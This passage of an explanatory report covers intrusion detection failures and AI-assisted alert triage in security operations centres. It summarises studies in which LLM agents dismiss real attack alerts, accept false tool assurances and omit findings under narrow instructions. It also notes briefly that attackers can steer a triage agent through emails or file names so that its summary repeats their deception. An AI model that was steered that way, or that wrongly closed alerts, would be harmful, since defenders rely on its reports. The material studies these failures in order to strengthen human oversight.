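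Organisation A's failure was mostly one of compliance, because the alerts existed and the staff did not act on them. Excess trust in silence explains little of it. Suppose a SOC can examine 400 alerts a day and receives 3,000, including 1,000 high-severity ones that are all false. An analyst who works through them in order of severity will never open a medium-severity alert, whatever she thinks of the detector, so for her it has the same effect as no alert. These numbers are invented, but CISA's account describes the same combination of too many alerts and misleading severity ratings.

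The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that Organisation A's staff also had limited authority and no procedures for escalating problems. The organisation had several SOCs with different EDR products, and none could see the others' alerts. Paganini adds that when something was unclear, the analysts' default response was to wait. Under those conditions, even an analyst who distrusted all her tools might have waited.

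Trust may have played some part. Someone who closes an alert because nobody recognises the server must believe that unexplained activity is usually harmless. Organisation A had good grounds for that belief, since nearly all its alerts were false. The mistake was to treat not knowing what the server did as evidence that its alert was false. The server controlled many other machines, which was a reason to keep asking what it was.

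WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from a security information service for the water sector, attributes Organisation B's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, and rules out a bigger budget as the reason. CISA likewise emphasises people and procedures. Both explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two organisations cannot show which difference mattered most. The attacks also differed, because the phishing emails at Organisation A came from an internal address and those at Organisation B came from outside. This may affect how many people click, but it hardly explains how a SOC handles an alert.

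Despite Organisation B's quick start, the red team gained access to every employee's mailbox through the cloud, and Paganini notes that some cloud alerts arrived only after the team had got in. If the utility had judged its defences by those first 20 minutes, it would have overestimated how well they covered the rest of the network.

Organisation A would also have struggled to discover its weakness from its own records. ComplianceHub.Wiki argues that an auditor could have found EDR software, several SOCs and records of analysts reviewing alerts, and passed them all. Those records would have listed the dismissed alert as completed work.

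### The French tax office: a check in the wrong place

In June 2026 an intruder used the stolen passwords of staff at France's tax administration, the DGFIP, to copy taxpayers' data. Neither the DGFIP's monitoring nor that of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, detected the theft.

The DGFIP's SOC knew that passwords were leaking and reset them whenever it discovered a compromised account or a contractor reported one. According to ANSSI's *Rapport d'incident* (2026), the SOC reset the password of an account that the intruder used on 23 and 24 June and checked the account's activity on one staff portal. But the data had left through a second portal, which was connected to a network that government ministries share and which the SOC did not monitor.

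The analysts did more than wait for an alert. They acted on a warning and looked for further damage, but only where their monitoring reached, and their check of one portal provided no evidence about the other. ANSSI recommends a wider investigation after every compromised account, but acknowledges that the number of accounts made this too time-consuming for the SOC to do exhaustively. Several dozen staff passwords had leaked over three months, probably from computers that the DGFIP did not manage.

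ANSSI lists four detectable signs: night-time log-ins, abnormal volumes of data, connections from malicious addresses and large-scale automated copying. No mechanism brought these signs together. An analyst who saw only a late log-in might reasonably have assumed that a colleague was working overtime.

ANSSI's monitoring was a weaker second check than it might have seemed. In a summary of the incident, ANSSI says its sensors sit only where traffic passes between the ministries' network and the internet, and that it has no access to application records. It also had no detection rule for this kind of theft. Neither ANSSI nor the other organisation that was monitoring raised an alert, but neither was well placed to see the data leave.

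The error came to light at 13:50 on 12 August, when somebody claimed responsibility for the theft on an online forum. ANSSI notified the DGFIP at 16:32. The first data had been stolen seven weeks earlier. The next day the same person claimed a second undetected theft, of land-registry data, which had taken place between 27 July and 8 August.

The first theft affected almost 353,000 individuals and 252,000 businesses or self-employed people. The second affected nearly 435,000 households, according to a Senate finance committee note cited in The Hacker News' *French Tax Data Theft Using Stolen Staff Passwords Went Undetected for Seven Weeks* (2026). To contain the damage, the DGFIP cut staff and partners off from the portal involved, which significantly disrupted its own services and those of its partners.

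In August, the ministry responsible said that access checks had failed to reveal the theft because the attack was sophisticated. ANSSI concluded the following month that it was not. The difference affects how far the DGFIP's monitoring can be trusted. The absence of past alerts would still be fairly reassuring if only an exceptional attacker could have escaped notice, but less so if stolen passwords and an unmonitored portal were enough, because many other people could then have done the same.

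### How long do intruders stay undetected?

The thief's announcement was an unusual way to find out, but outsiders often learn of an intrusion before the victim does. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates breaches for its clients. In its 2025 investigations, victims discovered the breach themselves in 52% of cases and heard about it from an external party in 34%, according to SecurityWeek.

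Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 2015, it was 146 days. By these figures, it is not unusual that the hospital analyst's intruder was still undiscovered after six days.

The median conceals large differences between cases:

| Cases investigated by Mandiant in 2025 | Typical dwell time |
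|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days |
| Victim discovered the breach itself | 9 days |
| An outsider told the victim | 25 days |
| Espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 days |

The split between internal and external discovery comes from an article reposted on longform.social. The figure for espionage and North Korean workers (people who obtain jobs at foreign companies under false pretences) comes from a summary by Endigest. Even when victims found the intruder themselves, they typically took more than a week, so an attack can count as "detected internally" even if the first alert did not work. The victim may have found it through a late alert, a lucky observation or a routine check like the one at Equifax, where the intruders had been inside for nearly three months.

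Mandiant (2026) attributes the recent rise largely to intruders who stay for a long time, often on edge devices. These devices, which include the Ivanti gateways, connect an organisation's network to the outside world and usually lack standard monitoring. Organisations have put a lot of monitoring software on workstations and servers, so an intruder who stays on a gateway may avoid most of it.

Mandiant sells investigations and security products, and its figures come from clients that had a breach serious enough to call for help. These clients may differ from the average victim in size, wealth or the kind of attacker they attract. A shorter median could also reflect more intruders announcing themselves early, for example with a ransom demand, rather than better detectors.

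Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody discovers, so the encouraging fall in the median from 146 days to 14 applies only to those. If one intrusion in five is never discovered, the median for all intrusions is the time by which victims had discovered 62.5% of the known ones. That is at least 14 days and probably much longer. If half are never discovered, there is no finite median.

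A red-team test avoids this problem because the testers know about the intrusion whether or not the defenders do. It can therefore record a complete failure to detect, while Mandiant's statistics omit such failures. In early 2023 CISA tested a US federal agency without notice, imitating a hostile state's hackers partly to measure how long they could stay in its network. There are too few such tests to give a national average, and red teams follow rules that real intruders ignore.

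### What does a false silence cost?

The most direct consequence of trusting a failed defence is that an intruder has longer to find valuable data, collect passwords and set up other ways back in. At the DGFIP, almost five weeks passed between the first theft and the start of the second. The second used a different route, through a land surveyor's computer, so discovering the first theft promptly might not have prevented it. But the DGFIP would have known in June that somebody was taking its data, and could have watched its other portals more closely.

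False reassurance can also lead an organisation to keep equipment that it should replace. Suppose that intruders have compromised 20% of a certain type of gateway, and that a checker finds 90% of compromised gateways and never flags a clean one. After a clean result, the risk that a gateway is compromised falls to 2.4%. If replacing the gateway costs $100,000 and leaving an intruder on it would cost $2 million, replacement is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 5%, so the owner should keep a gateway that passes the check.

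Now suppose that half the intruders can deceive the checker completely. It then finds only 45% of compromised gateways, and the risk after a clean result is 12.1%. The owner sees the same message but should replace the device. Repeated scans would add little, like the repeated quiet nights in the earlier example. CISA used similar reasoning when it urged Ivanti's customers to consider the significant risk that an intruder was still present when deciding whether to keep operating the gateways.

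Learning that a defence has failed also casts doubt on its earlier results. A company might scan its gateway every week for six months, record 26 clean results, and then discover that intruders can fake a clean result. All 26 are then doubtful, and the company may have relied on them when it let a partner connect or deleted old records. The doubt extends back to the last time somebody had independent evidence that the device was clean.

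Finding one intruder does not rule out earlier ones. Equifax's device had left encrypted traffic uninspected for at least 10 months before the known breach began, so the lack of alerts in those months was no evidence that other intruders had stayed away.

An organisation can sometimes find out whether anybody got in while a defence was failing by checking records from other systems, if it still has them. ComplianceHub.Wiki advises companies to compare how long they keep logs with how long an intruder might go unnoticed. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and discovers that a detector stopped working 300 days ago, it cannot tell whether anybody got in during the first 210 days. It may then have to replace passwords and rebuild machines that were never compromised.

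## Does adding AI to alert handling reduce the problem?

Organisation A's analysts received thousands of false alarms, and they closed a real alert because they could not work out what a server was for. AI triage software, now often built on a large language model (LLM), investigates alerts before a person sees them, and it could help with both problems. But it also determines which alerts nobody sees, so its mistakes can be as hard to notice as a detector's.

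### A second place for misses

Suppose the hospital's EDR software raises an alert about an unfamiliar program on a file server. A triage system first searches the SIEM for other alerts from that server, recent activity by the same account and earlier alerts from the same rule. It then scores the alert or writes an explanation of what probably happened. Finally, it closes the alert as harmless or passes it to an analyst.

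The share of attacks that reach the analyst now depends on both the detector and the triage system:

share reaching a person = *s*(1 − *c*)

Here *s* is the detector's sensitivity and *c* is the share of true alerts that triage wrongly closes. If the detector has 90% sensitivity and triage wrongly closes 5% of true alerts, the combined sensitivity is 85.5%. Of every 100 attacks, the detector misses 10 and triage wrongly closes the alerts for another 4.5 on average, so misses rise by 45%.

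The calculation treats each attack as a single alert. An attack that sets off three alerts escapes triage only if the system closes all three. If its errors were independent, the system would miss one such attack in 8,000. But a model that works from the same instructions and the same logs is likely to repeat its mistake, so the chance of missing the attack could be close to one in 20.

People also dismiss real alerts during triage. In Roden and Layman's experiment, participants dismissed an average of 22% of the real alerts in one group and 31% in the other. An AI system that replaced them and wrongly closed 5% of real alerts would be a clear improvement. If the AI instead filtered alerts before people saw them, its errors would add to theirs. Even at the lower human error rate, only about 67 of 100 attacks would be flagged by the detector, passed on by the AI and recognised by the person.

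### The alternative may be an alert that nobody reads

The strongest argument for AI triage is that it can process every alert, which many SOCs cannot. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If analysts ignore real and false alerts in the same proportion, the 90% detector flags 90 of 100 attacks but analysts read the alerts for only about 30. With the AI, they read the alerts for 85.5, provided it closes enough false alarms for them to read everything else.

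Analysts choose which alerts to open, so 30 may be too low for a team with good severity ratings. It could easily be too high at Organisation A, where many false alarms were rated higher than the real alerts.

AI triage does not directly help detect the 10 attacks that raise no alert, but it may help indirectly if analysts use the time it saves for threat hunting. If a well-staffed SOC already reads every alert and judges all of them correctly, adding the AI would make it miss 4.5 more attacks. The extra hunting would then have to find almost a third of the 14.5 missed attacks to make up for that loss. A SOC that used the saving to cut its night shift would still miss the additional attacks and would do no extra hunting to find them.

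### A tool that prompts analysts to look

Some support tools leave the decision to the analyst. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) built one for a commercial SOC and describe it in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, a paper from a symposium held with the NDSS security conference. The tool is a checklist with automatic searches, not an AI model. The analyst uses it to check whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts relate to it, what the machine was doing, and what evidence there is of an attack. The tool fills in the simplest items and runs prepared searches when the analyst clicks on others.

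The researchers first watched five junior analysts work without the tool. The analysts thought aloud during 400 investigations of 200 alerts. The researchers had created 22 of those alerts by replaying traffic from ten attacks. About a year later, four other junior analysts used the tool for 36 investigations of 18 of the same alerts. The table gives the share of attack-alert investigations in which analysts gathered each kind of information.

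| Information gathered about attack alerts | Without the tool (44 investigations) | With the tool (20 investigations) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the alert | 80% | 100% |
| Related alerts | 50% | 100% |
| Context about the machine | 98% | 95% |
| Evidence of an attack | 89% | 100% |

Analysts with the tool also needed fewer actions for each attack alert, a median of 5.5 instead of 8. They saved no actions on harmless alerts, and some kept investigating after they had enough evidence to dismiss the alert.

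The analysts investigated more thoroughly with the tool, but only four people used it, so individual differences could explain part of the improvement. Kersten and colleagues do not report whether the analysts reached the right verdict more often. They cite their earlier work, in which following the same steps raised the odds of a correct verdict by 167%. For an analyst who would otherwise be right half the time, that means being right about 73% of the time.

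This kind of checklist cannot close a real alert, so it doesn't add a second point where an attack can be missed. But a person still has to investigate every alert, so the checklist isn't enough help for a SOC that ignores two-thirds of its alerts.

### CyberAlly and the port exercises

*CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant for defenders in training exercises that goes further and removes alerts before anyone reads them. In the exercises, one team attacks a replica of a shipping port's computer systems and another defends it. A two-day event produced more than 60,000 alert messages. About 2,500 remained after the researchers excluded background noise, and 210 after they removed duplicates.

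CyberAlly's filter drops alerts whose wording closely resembles that of earlier ones. It then compares each remaining alert with the 15 most similar examples in its training data, labels it benign or suspicious, and discards those it labels benign. The LLM GPT-4o receives each suspicious alert with information about the network and past incidents, and writes a summary, recommended actions and its reasoning. The defenders read these in a chat channel and decide whether to open a case.

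The filter's reported sensitivity was 96.8%. If that figure holds for real attacks, the filter discards 3.2% of the true alerts it examines, which lowers the overall sensitivity of a 90% sensitive detector to about 87%. The filter's sensitivity rose as high as 99.97% when the researchers added extra copies of malicious alerts to the data, but those higher figures may be inflated if copies of the same alert appear in both the training data and the test data. Removing duplicate alerts can also lose attacks. An alert about a second infected machine may look so much like the first alert that the filter drops it, and the defenders then clean only one machine.

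Mohsin and colleagues report that when defenders worked with CyberAlly in the exercises, the share of alerts that were false fell from 70% to 35%, investigations took one hour instead of three, and the average response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes. The defenders may also have become faster through practice.

They describe misclassifications as rare but give no miss rate, and the false-alarm figures aren't enough to calculate one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 alerts are real. A filter that keeps all 300 and lets through 162 false alarms produces a queue that is 35% false, and so does one that wrongly discards 30 real alerts and lets through 145 false alarms. The organisers were in a good position to tell these cases apart, because the attacking team knew what it had done.

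Early in the exercises, the defenders checked all of CyberAlly's suggestions by hand, but later they intervened only when they thought it necessary. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this change to trust that the system earned through accurate work. They may be right, but a team that never learned of a wrongly closed alert would also have come to intervene less.

### How often does AI close a real alert?

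Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured wrong closures directly. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. They then gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack, one at a time to GPT-4.1, an LLM from 2025. The model could search the surrounding records before escalating or dismissing each alert.

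The researchers tested five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest, a few searches followed by a verdict, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2%. Even at the lower rate, adding the model to a detector with 90% sensitivity would reduce the overall sensitivity to about 54%.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. In the approach where each result guided the next search, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned some. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. The model relied too much on the lack of results, as operators do when they assume that no alert means no attack.

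Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One kind of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The five approaches also tended to miss the same attack alerts. All five missed 26 of the 225, compared with about 9 if their errors had been unrelated.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system of four AI agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, and the second runs the searches. The third challenges the proposed verdict without seeing the private reasoning behind it. The fourth makes the final decision or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that came from the attack, and the published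 scores imply that only about 12 of those escalations were false.

In a SOC where attacks are rare, most of the alerts escalated to analysts would still be false. Twelve false escalations from 1,022 harmless alerts is a rate of about 1.2%. The SOC mentioned earlier received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which about one in 10,000 was real. At the same rate, its analysts would see some 280 false escalations a day alongside two real ones. A large team could manage that queue, but real attacks would still be rare in it.

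Both the good and bad results depend on an unusual set of alerts. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, slightly better than AIDA. Most of these alerts also concerned scanning for weaknesses, not a successful break-in. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells its analysts to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines, so some of the model's "misses" might have been correct there.

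AIDA's test also used the alerts whose failures had guided its design, so a new attack would be a harder test. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 40.4% is not a good estimate of the error rate of current products. The finding about empty searches is more likely to apply to them, because both people and AI systems can mistake a failed search for evidence that there was no attack.

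A working SOC would find it hard to measure how often its AI wrongly closes a real alert. If one alert in 10,000 is real and the AI closes 5% of the real ones, about one closure in 200,000 is wrong. To find about five wrong closures, a team would have to reinvestigate about a million closed alerts.

Fieldwork can more easily show how analysts use such a system. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months in a university's SOC. During the last four months, analysts could choose to use an AI companion on real alerts. The study examined, among other things, whether they would close tickets on the companion's recommendation. Their willingness to do so is evidence that they trusted it, but cannot show that the trust was justified.

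### First impressions of an AI system

Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance as a greater danger than hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs sometimes produce. One of them said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Many were willing to adopt LLMs anyway, citing pressure from competitors.

An AI system's early performance may affect how much people check it later. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) asked people in a simulated SOC to triage harmless alerts, real attacks and misleading cases with advice from an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants who received correct advice early on often came to accept it almost automatically and decided faster as the session went on. Those who received misleading advice early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even after it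 had improved.

Participants also accepted advice more readily when it was firmly worded, and a run of confident recommendations led them to start accepting advice automatically sooner. Some cited the tool's tone as a reason for agreeing with it.

The evidence for these effects is thin. The methods section doesn't give the number of participants, and the paper reports no statistical tests. It states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet the results compare people who encountered an early error with people who did not. Perhaps only some participants noticed the error, in which case the difference may reflect how watchful they already were. The pattern is plausible, but Malamas and Koutras provide no basis for estimating its size.

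If early success does lead to automatic acceptance, AI triage is especially likely to cause it, because nearly all alerts are harmless. Suppose an analyst carefully checks the system's first 1,000 closures at a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real. If the system wrongly closes 5% of real alerts, she has a 99.5% chance of finding no mistakes. If it wrongly closes half of them, she still has a 95% chance of finding none. She therefore learns very little from 1,000 correct closures about how often the system closes real alerts, but they may be enough to make her stop checking.

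### AI models accept reassurance too

A triage system depends on other tools for its evidence, so it matters whether an AI model notices when one of them is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied this in a related task, where LLMs looked for vulnerabilities in code. Each model received code with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao sometimes replaced the true notes with false ones, which either described a safety check that did not exist (a false assurance) or reported that a real check was missing (a false alarm).

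The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions (self-contained pieces of code) in the comparison when given true notes, and 64% when given false assurances. False assurances significantly reduced detection for four of the seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any configuration. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it.

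The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. But when asked in a separate step to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao conclude that the main problem is a failure to check, which is also the usual explanation for omission errors in people. One model, which labelled nearly everything vulnerable, was unaffected by either kind of false note.

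One remedy, rewording the assurances as claims to verify, raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop it, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help. The most successful remedy used a separate request to check every note, then showed the model which notes the code contradicted. On new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

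The same weakness would be serious in a SOC, although alert triage differs from code auditing. Some of the compromised Ivanti gateways passed their integrity check. An AI system given this clean result might well have closed a related alert, and could have cited the check as proof. The remedy is also limited here, because an intruder who controls a gateway may control every record the model could use for comparison. In a code audit, the model can compare a note about the code with the code itself.

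Narrow instructions can also cause AI models to leave out serious findings. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models written descriptions of chest scans that contained both a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the life-threatening one nearly every time. They reported it in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, and never when told to report only the nodule.

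Models differed greatly in a smaller test of three flagship models. GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when its task was the nodule, though only nine pairs of answers were usable for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, even when its instructions forbade this. A model that leaves out a finding on request is following instructions, so the problem is partly how people write them. A triage system told only to decide whether a log-in alert is genuine might not mention that the server stopped sending logs an hour later.

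Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model read each narrow report alongside the original description and looked for anything important the report had left out. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases, but it also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with nothing dangerous to find, or about 12%. At 24,000 alerts a day, that rate would mean almost 3,000 false alerts a day, so a SOC would probably use the second model only for its most important systems.

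### What can a person check with only a summary and an approve button?

Designers often require a person's approval to guard against AI errors. The objection is that a person who sees only a summary and an approve button cannot check the AI's work, because the summary contains only what the AI found and considered relevant. If the AI searched the wrong hour of the log, it will report that it found nothing suspicious, and the analyst cannot tell that the important entries came later.

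Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that without enough information to supervise a system, human oversight becomes "an accountability ritual rather than a security mechanism". A fluent explanation of why an alert is false may leave out weak signals that an analyst would have investigated. The analyst whose name is on the ticket is then responsible for a decision she had no real influence over.

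In the two-stage example, the AI wrongly closes 4.5 of every 100 attacks. If the analyst sees only convincing summaries and approves them all, 85.5 attacks still reach her team for investigation. If she opens the original records and catches half of the wrong closures, 87.75 do. But at the 16 to 21 seconds per alert that Roden and Layman's participants needed, checking 4,484 alerts would take between 19 and 27 hours a day, and searching the records properly would take much longer. A full check therefore restores the workload that the AI was supposed to remove.

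Explanations do not necessarily solve this. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AI tool explained its results, but analysts made limited use of it and their accuracy did not improve. An explanation that links each claim to the original log entry at least lets the analyst check the claim, but it can't link to an entry that the AI never found.

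Approval is more useful when the AI proposes an action. An analyst who is asked to let the AI disconnect a server may know that surgeons are using it, even if she has no time to study the evidence. CyberAlly needed approval for major actions, and its defenders reversed some blocks it had imposed by mistake. But it archived, without approval, the alerts it classified as benign. The approval step therefore protected the port against harmful actions by the AI, but not against missed attacks. To help catch those, a SOC also has to require people to review some of the alerts the AI closes.

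An intruder can make the summary even less reliable. Dykstra warns that outsiders can steer an AI agent by influencing the material it processes, and in a SOC some of that material, such as emails and file names, comes from attackers. If this material gives a false account of what happened, the AI may repeat it in its summary. The analyst's approval is then not an independent check, because the same deception has misled both her and the AI. To discover the deception, she would need a record that the intruder could not alter and enough time to read it.

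## Which working practices and displays keep people checking?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some get people to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their answer before they see the machine's. Others help people understand how reliable the machine is, for example by explaining its output. Much of the evidence comes from students, doctors and trainee teachers, and more of it concerns wrong advice than missing alerts.

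### Practising with an aid that fails

A trainer can arrange for an analyst to see her detector miss an attack, which she might otherwise never see. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this kind of training in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the tanks and flow meters themselves, but each reading appeared only after a click and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers could count the checks.

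All the students heard a warning that the aid might fail. One group then practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. The other group practised with an aid that made no mistakes. In the 100-minute test, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond to the missed fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with misses. The group that had practised with misses had also been checking more while the aid was silent, at 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the other group.

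The percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, and with groups this small the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit also disappeared by the aid's second miss, which 18.2% of the trained group and 22.2% of the others overlooked. The untrained students had probably learned the same lesson from the first miss, because an unrepaired fault soon pushed the cabin's readings out of range. A SOC analyst may see no such sign after a real miss, so the benefit of training could last longer for her.

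The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking when the aid was silent. An exercise with a misleading AI summary may therefore do little to make an analyst examine servers that have raised no alerts. She needs separate practice with a missed attack, a dead sensor and a wrongly closed alert.

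*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a similar simulation with 88 students. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had also received one wrong diagnosis at the start. Among students who worked for two hours, those with the early failure checked 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference did not fade significantly. The study does not show whether it would last for months in a SOC.

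Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of them apparently had not properly taken in what they opened. A SOC that measures checking by logging which records an analyst opens would have counted all five as careful.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still made mistakes. Training helped but also added work, as trained students in the first experiment looked up about a third more readings during quiet periods. Bahner and colleagues do not report whether the students did worse on their other tasks.

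### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who must write down her own verdict before seeing the machine's has to look at the evidence, and can then compare the two. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with 240 trainee teachers, 160 of whom received AI advice. The trainees read about classroom problems and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half the AI's recommendations were misleading, though professionally worded.

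When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, compared with those who saw the advice first. For example, if 40% of those who saw the advice first were right, 56% of those who judged first would be. When the advice was correct, trainees who judged first had 0.82 times the odds of a right answer. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial drop in accuracy.

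Such a loss could matter when the AI is usually right. If people who see correct advice first are right 70% of the time, multiplying their odds of being right by 0.82 would reduce that to about 66%. On these invented starting figures, judging before seeing the advice gains 16 percentage points when the advice is misleading and loses 4 when it is correct. It therefore lowers overall accuracy if less than about a fifth of the advice is misleading. It could still be worthwhile in security, where wrongly dismissing an attack usually does more harm than investigating harmless activity.

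The loss may occur partly because people become attached to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether each answer was correct. Confidence can therefore lead people to keep their first answer whether it is right or wrong.

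A trial with doctors was less favourable to judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases and an assistant based on GPT-4. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. However, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it, so they had less to gain from protection against its errors than Yan's trainees did.

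Judging first also added an average of 92 seconds to a case, after Everett and colleagues excluded participants who had not followed the procedure. A similar delay on each of the 4,484 alerts a typical SOC receives in a day would add up to about 115 working hours, so a team could judge first only on selected cases.

The order matters for the AI as well. The doctors who judged the case first then pasted it into the AI system along with their answers. The system's instructions required an independent analysis, but transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced it. A SOC that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the analyst's verdict from the AI until the AI has given its own.

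Judging first can also fail if the analyst types "probably harmless" just to reach the next screen. It may be safer to ask her a narrower question, such as whether this account normally connects to that database, without showing her the AI's conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this. Showing people an AI model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by only 5.3 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. There was no such gap among people who answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But the gap is only weak evidence of overreliance, since good suggestions would be expected to help more than bad ones anyway.

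Neither arrangement directly helps with a missed attack, because without an alert analysts have no case to judge. A team has to create a case, for example by giving an analyst the records of a server with no alerts and asking for her assessment before she sees what the detector reported.

### How much of the work should people keep?

Another approach is to automate only part of the work, so that people stay familiar with the network and can take over if the software fails. In a US Air Force master's thesis, *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, Emge (2013) tested this with 19 network administrators. Each defended a small simulated network in four 20-minute runs, with software handling a different share of the alerts each time. Some used a mobile app that recommended a response to each alert. Others used a desktop system that gave no recommendations and required them to combine information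 from several windows.

| Share of alerts assigned to the software | Alerts resolved with the mobile app | Alerts resolved with the desktop system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| About 75% | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Less than 1% | 68.5% | 22.2% |
| None | 67.0% | 19.8% |

The 99.3% excludes a run in which the software failed and the administrator did not notice. In that run, 67.5% of the alerts went unresolved. Emge also saw administrators reading papers and chatting when the software was handling everything. He therefore recommends leaving about a quarter of the alerts to people who use the mobile app.

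The same division of alerts between software and user worked badly on the desktop. Assuming the software resolved its share as successfully as it did under full automation, desktop users resolved only about an eighth of the alerts left to them, while app users resolved nearly nine-tenths. A manager deciding what percentage of alerts to automate needs to consider how long each alert takes to understand.

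It is less clear that keeping some work made the administrators more aware of the network. Emge measured awareness partly by counting actions they took beyond those required. Desktop users took 30 such actions when the software handled three-quarters of the alerts and 3 when it handled all of them, which fits his argument. App users took 3 when it handled three-quarters and 21 when it handled all, which does not fit, although one person took all 21. The count also doesn't separate sensible checking from fiddling.

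The test involved no hidden attacks, and the alerts left to people in the 75% condition were the less serious ones. Administrators could therefore become quick at clearing overflowing mailboxes without practising decisions about serious alerts. To keep their skills, they would need some serious cases too, perhaps with the software ready to act if they took too long.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found complacency and automation bias at every degree of automation they tested, but difficulty returning to manual work only with the most automated aid. Leaving operators part of the work may therefore preserve their ability to take over without making them better at noticing when they need to.

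A SOC can also occasionally return whole tasks to analysts, for example by having them triage one type of alert by hand every Tuesday morning. The computer model of complacency described earlier reproduced people's recovery after such periods of manual control. The analysts would spend that morning on alerts that software might have handled faster, and if the alerts pile up, a real one could wait longer. An intruder who knew the timetable could also exploit it. Emge suggests research on automation that adjusts its share of the work to the circumstances, but his experiment used fixed shares.

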